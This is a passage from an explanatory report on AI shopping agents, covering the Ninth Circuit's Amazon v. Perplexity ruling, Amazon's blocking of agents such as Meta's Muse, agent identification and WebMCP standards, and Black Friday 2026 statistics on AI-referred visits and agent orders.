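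Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology." Amazon had not proved that agents were putting accounts at risk, and better evidence of that danger could weaken Smith's argument and lead to a different result.

### What the court left undecided

The court decided only what "access" means in the two anti-hacking laws, as applied to the Assistant on Amazon's site. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," it wrote. The court was also predicting the outcome from an early record, so Amazon could still try to prove its claims with more evidence.

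A different agent might fare worse, which is important for Muse. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the answer could change if a company had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the store directly.

| | Comet's Assistant | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task | The shopper | The shopper |
| Where the browser runs | The shopper's computer | Meta's cloud |
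| Whose computer contacts the store | The shopper's | Meta's |
| Is the company "accessing" the store? | Probably not, according to the Ninth Circuit | No ruling yet |

Meta could still argue that the shopper directs Muse and that an agent in the cloud is as much a tool as one on a laptop. The court's concern for users would apply to Muse's users too. But Meta couldn't rely on the fact that most helped Perplexity, which was that its agent connected to the store from the shopper's own computer. The opinion leaves open the possibility that the same request would be lawful from one computer and a federal offense from another, which would be an odd result. Wilson Sonsini advised companies that build agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and other companies' websites.

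Amazon still has other legal arguments, because the court didn't rule on contract or tort claims. Wilson Sonsini lists three possible claims: trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, in this case servers), tortious interference, and violation of the federal law against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, noted that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case on several legal theories against a company whose software helped brokers buy tickets. He expects courts to look closely at what agent makers do for their users, and to hold them responsible if they cross a line that nobody has yet defined.

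On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, 2026, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*). In its petition, Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court denied the request on September 10, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The case returned to Chesney's court, where Amazon can keep pursuing its claims under both laws.

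### Why Amazon doesn't have to let agents in

The Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity but didn't require Amazon to do anything. A store that loses a computer-fraud claim can still refuse to deal with an agent, either by using technical barriers or through its contract with the shopper.

In a footnote, the court preserved Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service for users. A shopper agrees to those terms when she opens an account. If she uses an agent that the terms forbid, Amazon may be able to close her account or sue her for breach of contract.

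An earlier case shows how much contracts can matter. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit agreed with the data company hiQ that collecting information from LinkedIn's public pages probably didn't violate the CFAA. But the lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the dispute ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction (Ropes & Gray, 2026). hiQ had accepted that agreement itself, however. A contract claim against the company that made a shopper's agent is harder if only the shopper has an agreement with Amazon.

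The ruling may therefore have moved some of the legal risk from Perplexity to its users. According to ComplexDiscovery, Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt compared the possible result to the recording industry's lawsuits against its own customers. Amazon would have good commercial reasons not to sue people trying to buy from it. Warning them or restricting their accounts would be cheaper and attract less attention.

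The facts in such disputes would also be hard to prove. Whether a shopper broke the rules could depend on what she told the agent and what it did next. She may have her side of the conversation, but the agent company may hold the record of which pages the agent visited and which buttons it pressed, and may delete that record on its own schedule.

#### Which agents Amazon blocks

Amazon uses two kinds of technical barriers. One is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the automated visitors it doesn't want. Bots can ignore this file. The other is a block on Amazon's servers, which reject the agent's requests.

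| Agent or bot | Amazon's action |
|---|---|
| Meta's Muse | Blocked in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Google's shopping agents | Plans to block them, reported in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's web-reading and search bots | Barred in robots.txt |
| Other bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral | Barred in robots.txt by August 2025 |
| Perplexity's Comet Assistant | Unwelcome, but no injunction in force |

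Amazon blocked Muse ten days after the Ninth Circuit turned down the rehearing request. It didn't need a court's permission to do so.

Some agents had already had trouble on Amazon when TechSpot reported the plans for OpenAI's and Google's agents. In TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon*, a reporter asked ChatGPT Agent to buy dental chews, but it couldn't do anything on the site. Gemini also failed. This was one reporter's test, and other versions of these agents may behave differently, but the result fits Amazon's stated policy.

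Amazon's robots.txt entries are older and cover more than shopping. Digiday's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* reported on additions noticed by the analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas, who thought Amazon was trying to stop AI companies from training models on its data. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* identified two of the OpenAI bots on the list. One fetches live pages to answer ChatGPT users' questions, and the other supports OpenAI's search engine. Blocking them can keep Amazon's current prices out of ChatGPT's answers, although neither bot makes purchases.

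OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had some sympathy with this approach. Asked in the fall of 2025 whether Amazon would follow Walmart into ChatGPT, he said he had no idea but added, "If I were them, I would fight back," according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025).

Even Amazon can lose sales by blocking agents. A shopper who has given Muse her shopping list may let it buy dental chews elsewhere instead of opening Amazon's app.

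### Agents that identify themselves

Many stores would like to keep out automated visitors such as bots that copy prices or buy up scarce goods for resale, but still admit agents that bring customers. Suppose 100 automated visitors reach the pet shop and 20 of them are agents with real customers. If the shop can't tell which ones they are, it has to admit all 100 or lose the 20.

Browsers already send websites a short label, the user-agent string, that identifies the visiting software. Amazon wanted Perplexity to use it to show when the Assistant was active. But the label is only text, so a store can't be sure that a visitor claiming to be a well-known agent really is one.

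Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard that Cloudflare helped develop, replaces this unsupported claim with a digital signature. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key at a fixed web address and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent signs its requests with the private key, and the store, or a security company working for it, uses the public key to check the signature. Each signature works for only one website and soon expires, so one copied from the pet shop wouldn't work at another store.

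Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, builds on the same method. It lets a store check whether Visa has approved the agent and whether the agent has come to browse or to pay. The agent can also pass on payment details and information that helps the store recognize a returning customer. The pet shop could then give a regular customer her usual discount even though an agent placed the order.

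Identification also makes an agent easier to block, which is the main reason agent companies might resist it. Amazon said during the lawsuit that labeling the Assistant would let Amazon block it. A company gains nothing by identifying its agent to a store that always refuses it. At stores that admit identified agents, the agent faces fewer interruptions and its payments are more likely to go through. Signatures are therefore likely to spread first among stores that want agents' business, and they do little to resolve the dispute with Amazon.

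### Tools on the store's own pages

A store that welcomes browser agents can also make its pages easier for them to use. WebMCP, a proposed web standard that engineers at Google and Microsoft developed, lets a page give an agent a list of "tools," each with a description and the information it needs. The agent can then call a tool directly instead of guessing which button to press. A simplified, made-up example for the pet shop might look like this:

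```json
{
  "name": "choose_delivery",
  "description": "Set the delivery speed for this order",
  "options": ["standard", "express"]
}
```

The tool lets the agent send "express" and have the page select that delivery option, instead of finding the delivery menu in a screenshot, clicking it and checking that the right option is selected. Shopify brought WebMCP to its checkout in September 2026, so its merchants could serve agents this way without writing their own tools.

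Unlike a UCP purchase in Gemini, a WebMCP purchase happens in a browser on the store's own page, where the shopper can watch or take over. The store keeps its design, product recommendations and payment page. It can also limit which tools it offers agents. The pet shop, for example, could provide tools for the address and delivery but leave the final "Pay" button to the customer.

This gives a store some of what Amazon wants without a ban. The store learns that software is using its tools, decides what the software can do with them, and can refuse an order it doesn't trust. It doesn't have to know which company made the agent, though it could also ask for a signature. But an agent doesn't have to use the tools. If the pet shop leaves payment out of them, a browser agent may still be able to find and press the "Pay" button on the page.

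## Where people and agents have bought so far

Browser agents, the subject of Amazon's lawsuit, placed four out of five agent orders that Forter recorded in the week of Black Friday 2026. But all agents combined placed well under 1 percent of online orders. Far more people used AI to decide what to buy and then paid for it themselves.

### Three ways to count AI shopping

Reports on AI shopping use three measures that are easy to confuse. AI-referred visits count people who follow a link from an assistant to a store. AI-influenced sales count purchases in which AI played any part. Agent orders count only purchases placed by a shopping agent. The table shows how each measure applies to someone who wants headphones.

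| What happens | AI-referred visit | AI-influenced sale | Agent order |
|---|---|---|---|
| She follows a link from ChatGPT to a store and leaves without buying | Yes | No | No |
| She follows the link and buys | Yes | Yes | No |
| She reads ChatGPT's advice, then types in the store's address and buys | No | Yes | No |
| She pays inside Gemini | No | Yes | Yes |
| She tells Muse to buy the headphones, and it does | No | Yes | Yes |

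Forter treats a purchase inside ChatGPT or Gemini as an agent order, even if the shopper picked the product herself, because the assistant submits the order to the store.

Influenced sales are the hardest to count. If ChatGPT recommends headphones and the shopper then types in the store's address, the store logs an ordinary visit and has no record of the recommendation.

### Visits from AI assistants

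AI-referred visits to US retail sites rose 91 percent on Cyber Monday 2026 from a year earlier, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Adobe counts a visit as AI-referred when someone clicks a link in an AI chat service or browser. The company sells web traffic analysis software to retailers, and its holiday data covers more than a trillion visits.

Growth looked much faster in 2025. Restaurant Business' *On Black Friday, a glimpse at how AI shopping might impact restaurants* reported Adobe's figure of an 805 percent increase for Black Friday that year. For Cyber Monday, Adobe's two-year increase of 1,373 percent implies that visits rose about 671 percent between 2024 and 2025. The number of visits does not show the sharp slowdown suggested by the drop from 671 to 91 percent.

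| Cyber Monday | AI-referred visits (2024 = 100) | Increase over the year before | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | – | – |
| 2025 | 771 | 671 | 671% |
| 2026 | 1,473 | 702 | 91% |

The increase in AI-referred visits to stores was slightly larger in 2026 than in 2025, but the growth rate fell because the starting number was almost eight times as large. Growth rates also don't show how much of a store's traffic comes from AI. A store can report 700 percent growth when AI visits rise from 1 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000, which is still less than 0.1 percent of its traffic.

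Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, also found that visits from AI chats grew by 150 to 428 percent year over year in every quarter it measured, while total traffic grew by single-digit or low double-digit percentages. Its data covered 1.5 billion shoppers worldwide. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reports that Salesforce recorded a 123 percent increase for the 2026 Black Friday period.

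Adobe found that AI-referred visits on Cyber Monday were also 72 percent more likely to end in a purchase than visits from other sources, such as social media, email and paid search. If 3 in 100 of those other visits led to a sale, about 5 in 100 AI-referred visits would have. AI-referred visits also brought in 103 percent more revenue per visit. Together, these figures imply that the average order was about 18 percent larger, so most of the extra revenue came from more visits ending in a purchase.

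The comparison partly reflects who the visitors were. Someone who asks an assistant to compare headphones is probably closer to buying than someone who taps an advertisement on social media. But that difference also existed in 2025, when AI-referred visits were only 17 percent more likely to end in a purchase. Assistants may have become better at matching people with products, or more of their users may have been ready to buy. Adobe's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

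Adobe's browsing data is encouraging for retailers that worried about losing the chance to show customers other products. AI-referred visitors viewed 47 percent more pages per visit than other visitors, up from 2 percent more in 2025. People who came only to pay for a product they had already chosen would have needed fewer pages. Some of the gap exists because AI-referred visitors were less likely to leave immediately, which raises their average.

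Visits by agents are counted separately. The software company commercetools, whose platform runs online stores, said traffic from AI shopping agents quadrupled from the previous month during the sales week. Lagonsin (2026) noted in *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* that the company didn't give agents' share of all traffic. Many of these visits may not have involved a purchase, since an agent can check the price of headphones at ten stores and buy from only one. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reported that 77 percent of agents' interactions with websites took place on product and search pages, and that completing transactions ranked last among the other uses.

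### Purchases that AI influenced

Salesforce estimated that AI and agents influenced $14.2 billion of online sales worldwide on Black Friday 2025, including $3 billion in the United States, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Helps Drive Record $11.8B in Black Friday Online Spending*. Before the 2026 season, Salesforce forecast that AI would drive $75.8 billion, or about 21 percent, of the $357 billion that shoppers worldwide would spend online in Cyber Week.

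These amounts are large partly because the definition is broad. If a shopper asks an assistant one question about noise cancellation and then spends $300 on headphones, the full $300 may count as an influenced sale, even if she would have bought the same pair anyway. The estimates therefore don't measure how much extra spending AI caused.

PYMNTS's survey *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) found that heavy AI shoppers expected to spend 46 percent more than average. They also started with bigger budgets, so, as with Amazon's figures for Alexa for Shopping, AI may not have caused the extra spending.

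PYMNTS reported in October that 59.7 percent of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's website. That is a share of purchases rather than of spending, and it could include people who got help from Amazon's assistant. Even so, it suggests that many people who ask an AI what to buy then order from the store they already use.

*Black Friday 2026*, a PYMNTS study published in November, found that AI influenced shoppers' choice of store more than their choice of product. This is compatible with Amazon's share of completed purchases, since an assistant may often send people to Amazon. But if the study is right, Amazon has more to lose when an assistant recommends another store than that share suggests.

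### Purchases inside the chat

Walmart offers the most direct comparison between paying in a chat and paying on a store's site. Modern Retail reported in March 2026 that Walmart's conversion rate inside ChatGPT was about a third of the rate for products that required a click to its website.

Walmart didn't assign shoppers or products to the two groups at random, so some of the gap could come from what it sold in the chat. The comparison also favors the website if Walmart counted everyone who saw a product in the chat but only those who clicked a link to the website, since clicking already shows interest. Even so, the gap makes it hard to argue that removing the trip to the store's website greatly increased sales.

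Etsy's sales through Instant Checkout were also weak. Instacart said in March that only a very small percentage of its orders began with AI agents, although its customers paid on Instacart's own site.

Microsoft published much more favorable figures when it launched Copilot Checkout:

- Shopping journeys that included Copilot led to 53 percent more purchases within 30 minutes than journeys without it.
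- Journeys with Copilot were 194 percent more likely to end in a purchase when the person intended to shop.

Both come from Microsoft's internal data from before the checkout launched, so they cover Copilot only as an adviser and can't show whether people want to pay in it. They also compare people who chose to use Copilot with people who didn't.

That choice alone could produce a difference close to Microsoft's first figure. Suppose 30 percent of people who are ready to buy make a purchase, 5 percent of people who are just looking do, and Copilot has no effect on either group. If 40 percent of Copilot's users are ready to buy, 15 percent of all its users will make a purchase. If only 20 percent of other shoppers are ready to buy, 10 percent of all other shoppers will make a purchase. Copilot's users would then buy 50 percent more often.

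Microsoft's second figure covers only people with shopping intent, which should reduce this problem but doesn't remove it. Someone who wants headphones by Friday and someone who may replace hers next year both intend to shop. Microsoft could settle the question by offering Copilot's shopping features to a random half of its users and comparing what the two halves bought.

Microsoft's example for Brand Agents, the assistants that stores put on their own sites, has the same flaw. The sleepwear retailer Alexander Del Rossa saw conversion rates more than three times as high in visits where customers used the assistant, but customers who ask about sizes or delivery times were probably already more likely to buy.

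### Which agents placed orders

Forter's *Agentic BFCM 2026* (2026) has the most detailed public figures on agent orders. The table shows each agent's share of the agent orders on Forter's network.

| Agent | Nov. 23–29 | Sept. 1–Nov. 29 | Average order | How it checks out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | 47% | $229 | Store pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | 15% | $283 | Store pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | $238 | ACP |
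| Instinct | 6% | 8% | $230 | Store pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | 3% | $235 | Store pages |
| Google | 2% | 2% | $116 | UCP |

Muse wasn't sold to stores and didn't need their agreement, but it took the lead within three months of its launch. In the week of September 21, when Forter first detected Muse, agent orders were already up 229 percent from a month earlier.

The way agents bought changed just as quickly. In the week of September 7, 15 percent of agent orders went through stores' ordinary web pages, and the rest used a commerce protocol. By the week of November 23, the share going through store pages had risen to 80 percent.

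The protocols' share fell, but their number of orders did not, because Forter's total was 16 times as high at the end of November as in the first week of September. The table converts the shares into orders, starting from 100.

| | Early September | Late November | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through store pages | 15 | 1,280 | About 85 times |
| Through a protocol | 85 | 320 | About 4 times |
| All agent orders | 100 | 1,600 | 16 times |

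Protocol orders roughly quadrupled in 12 weeks, but browser agents grew much faster. These results are approximate because the total starts in the week of September 1 and the shares start a week later.

Muse, a new product, accounts for much of the shift. Without it, agent orders would have grown about sevenfold, and about 43 percent of them would have gone through protocols in late November. The balance between the two methods could change again if many stores blocked Muse as Amazon did.

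Agents' orders were also larger, averaging $218 during the peak season, compared with $98 for purchases people made directly. A few expensive orders raise that average. Over the 90 days to November 29, when the average was $237, 72 percent of agent orders were under $200 and 4 percent were over $1,000. Travel orders averaged $509. People may also hand agents the purchases that take the most research.

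Forter's counts cover only its own network, and the six agents don't include Amazon's Buy for Me. Forter has a commercial interest in these numbers. It advises stores to judge the identity and intent behind each order instead of blocking agents along with other bots, and it sells fraud prevention of that kind. Some of the growth could also reflect better detection, since an order from an agent that Forter doesn't recognize looks like an order from a person.

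### Agents' share of all orders

Forter reports that agent orders in Cyber Week were 197 times as high as in the 2025 peak season. It doesn't give agents' share of all orders, so that share could have risen from one in a million to 197 in a million, or started from a much larger share.

Shopify said AI agents were selling 3.3 times as much as on the previous Black Friday, but Ehsan (2026), in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*, pointed out that nobody had put a dollar figure on those sales either. Shopify's merchants sold more than $18 billion of goods over the whole weekend, up 24 percent, according to Nichols (2026), in *Shopify records 24 percent increase in Black Friday Cyber Monday sales*. Agents' sales were evidently growing much faster than total sales, though their original size is unknown.

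Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Over the same days in 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. Agents' share was therefore about 0.05 percent, or slightly less if Stripe's total grew in 2026.

Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, put agents' share at about one order in 6,150. Stripe's figure of $1 in $2,000 would mean roughly one order in 4,400 if agent orders on Stripe were 2.2 times as large as others, as they were at Forter's stores. This calculation combines data from different groups of stores, so it can only confirm that the two shares are of similar size.

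Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gave a much higher estimate, with agents accounting for 0.4 percent of orders and 0.2 percent of spending. The article's summary seems to attribute these figures to Forter, but its main text attributes them to another, unnamed dataset. They can't describe Forter's stores, because they imply that an agent's order is worth about half as much as the average order, while Forter found that it was worth more than twice as much as a direct purchase. Because their source is unknown, they are a weaker guide than Stripe's count.

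Even the higher estimate is tiny compared with the share of Black Friday shoppers who used AI to choose products, which Manic found was more than half. Lack of trust explains part of the difference. Wahba reported that 54 percent of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 percent trusted it to handle transactions. Most of that 23 percent evidently still make their own payments. If they had all let an agent make even one in a hundred of their purchases, agents' share of orders would have been several times what Stripe or Manic found.

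People in the industry disagreed about whether this was a failure. Brian Stempeck, whose company Evertune tracks how AI models portray brands, called agents' growth "definitely disappointing." Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, described agents as a "three-month-old technology" and said that people who tried them seemed to come back. His description fits Muse better than ChatGPT, which had offered its first checkout 14 months earlier.

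### What the figures mean for the January plans

People have used AI assistants to choose products, but the available evidence suggests that they mostly preferred to pay at a store. Many retailers wanted this arrangement too. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had expected people who chose products in a chat to want to pay there as well. Huxiu's explanation is that online stores had already made paying quick, while comparing products still took hours. On that view, in-chat checkout sped up the step where shoppers had the least time to save.

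These results don't fully test demand for checkout through AI agents. OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout before most of its promised stores had joined, so its low use shows little about demand for a checkout with many stores. Google's Universal Cart had been open for only six weeks by Black Friday. Google's 2 percent of agent orders on Forter's network is a poor result for a protocol with so many large backers, but it is too early to treat it as final.

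Browser agents are a more basic challenge to the case for UCP. Google argued that a common protocol would reduce the number of connections companies have to build, but a browser agent needs none if stores don't block it. Its purchases may be slower and more error-prone, but Muse could start buying from a shop on the day it launched. Besides a cheaper way to connect, protocols now have to offer stores and shoppers something better than an ordinary web page, such as reliable prices or loyalty discounts.

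Amazon's decision to keep its own store looks commercially sound so far, because agents place so few orders that blocking them costs Amazon little. That could change quickly if agent orders kept growing sixteenfold every three months, but a new product's first few months are a poor basis for such a forecast.

The figures are least encouraging for companies that hope to rely on fees from these purchases. Meta doesn't charge people to use Muse, and agents cost more to run than chatbots. According to Landymore, Meta hopes to cover the cost with transaction fees. If every agent order that Stripe recorded over the Black Friday weekend had carried the 4 percent fee that OpenAI once charged, the fees would have totaled $800,000.
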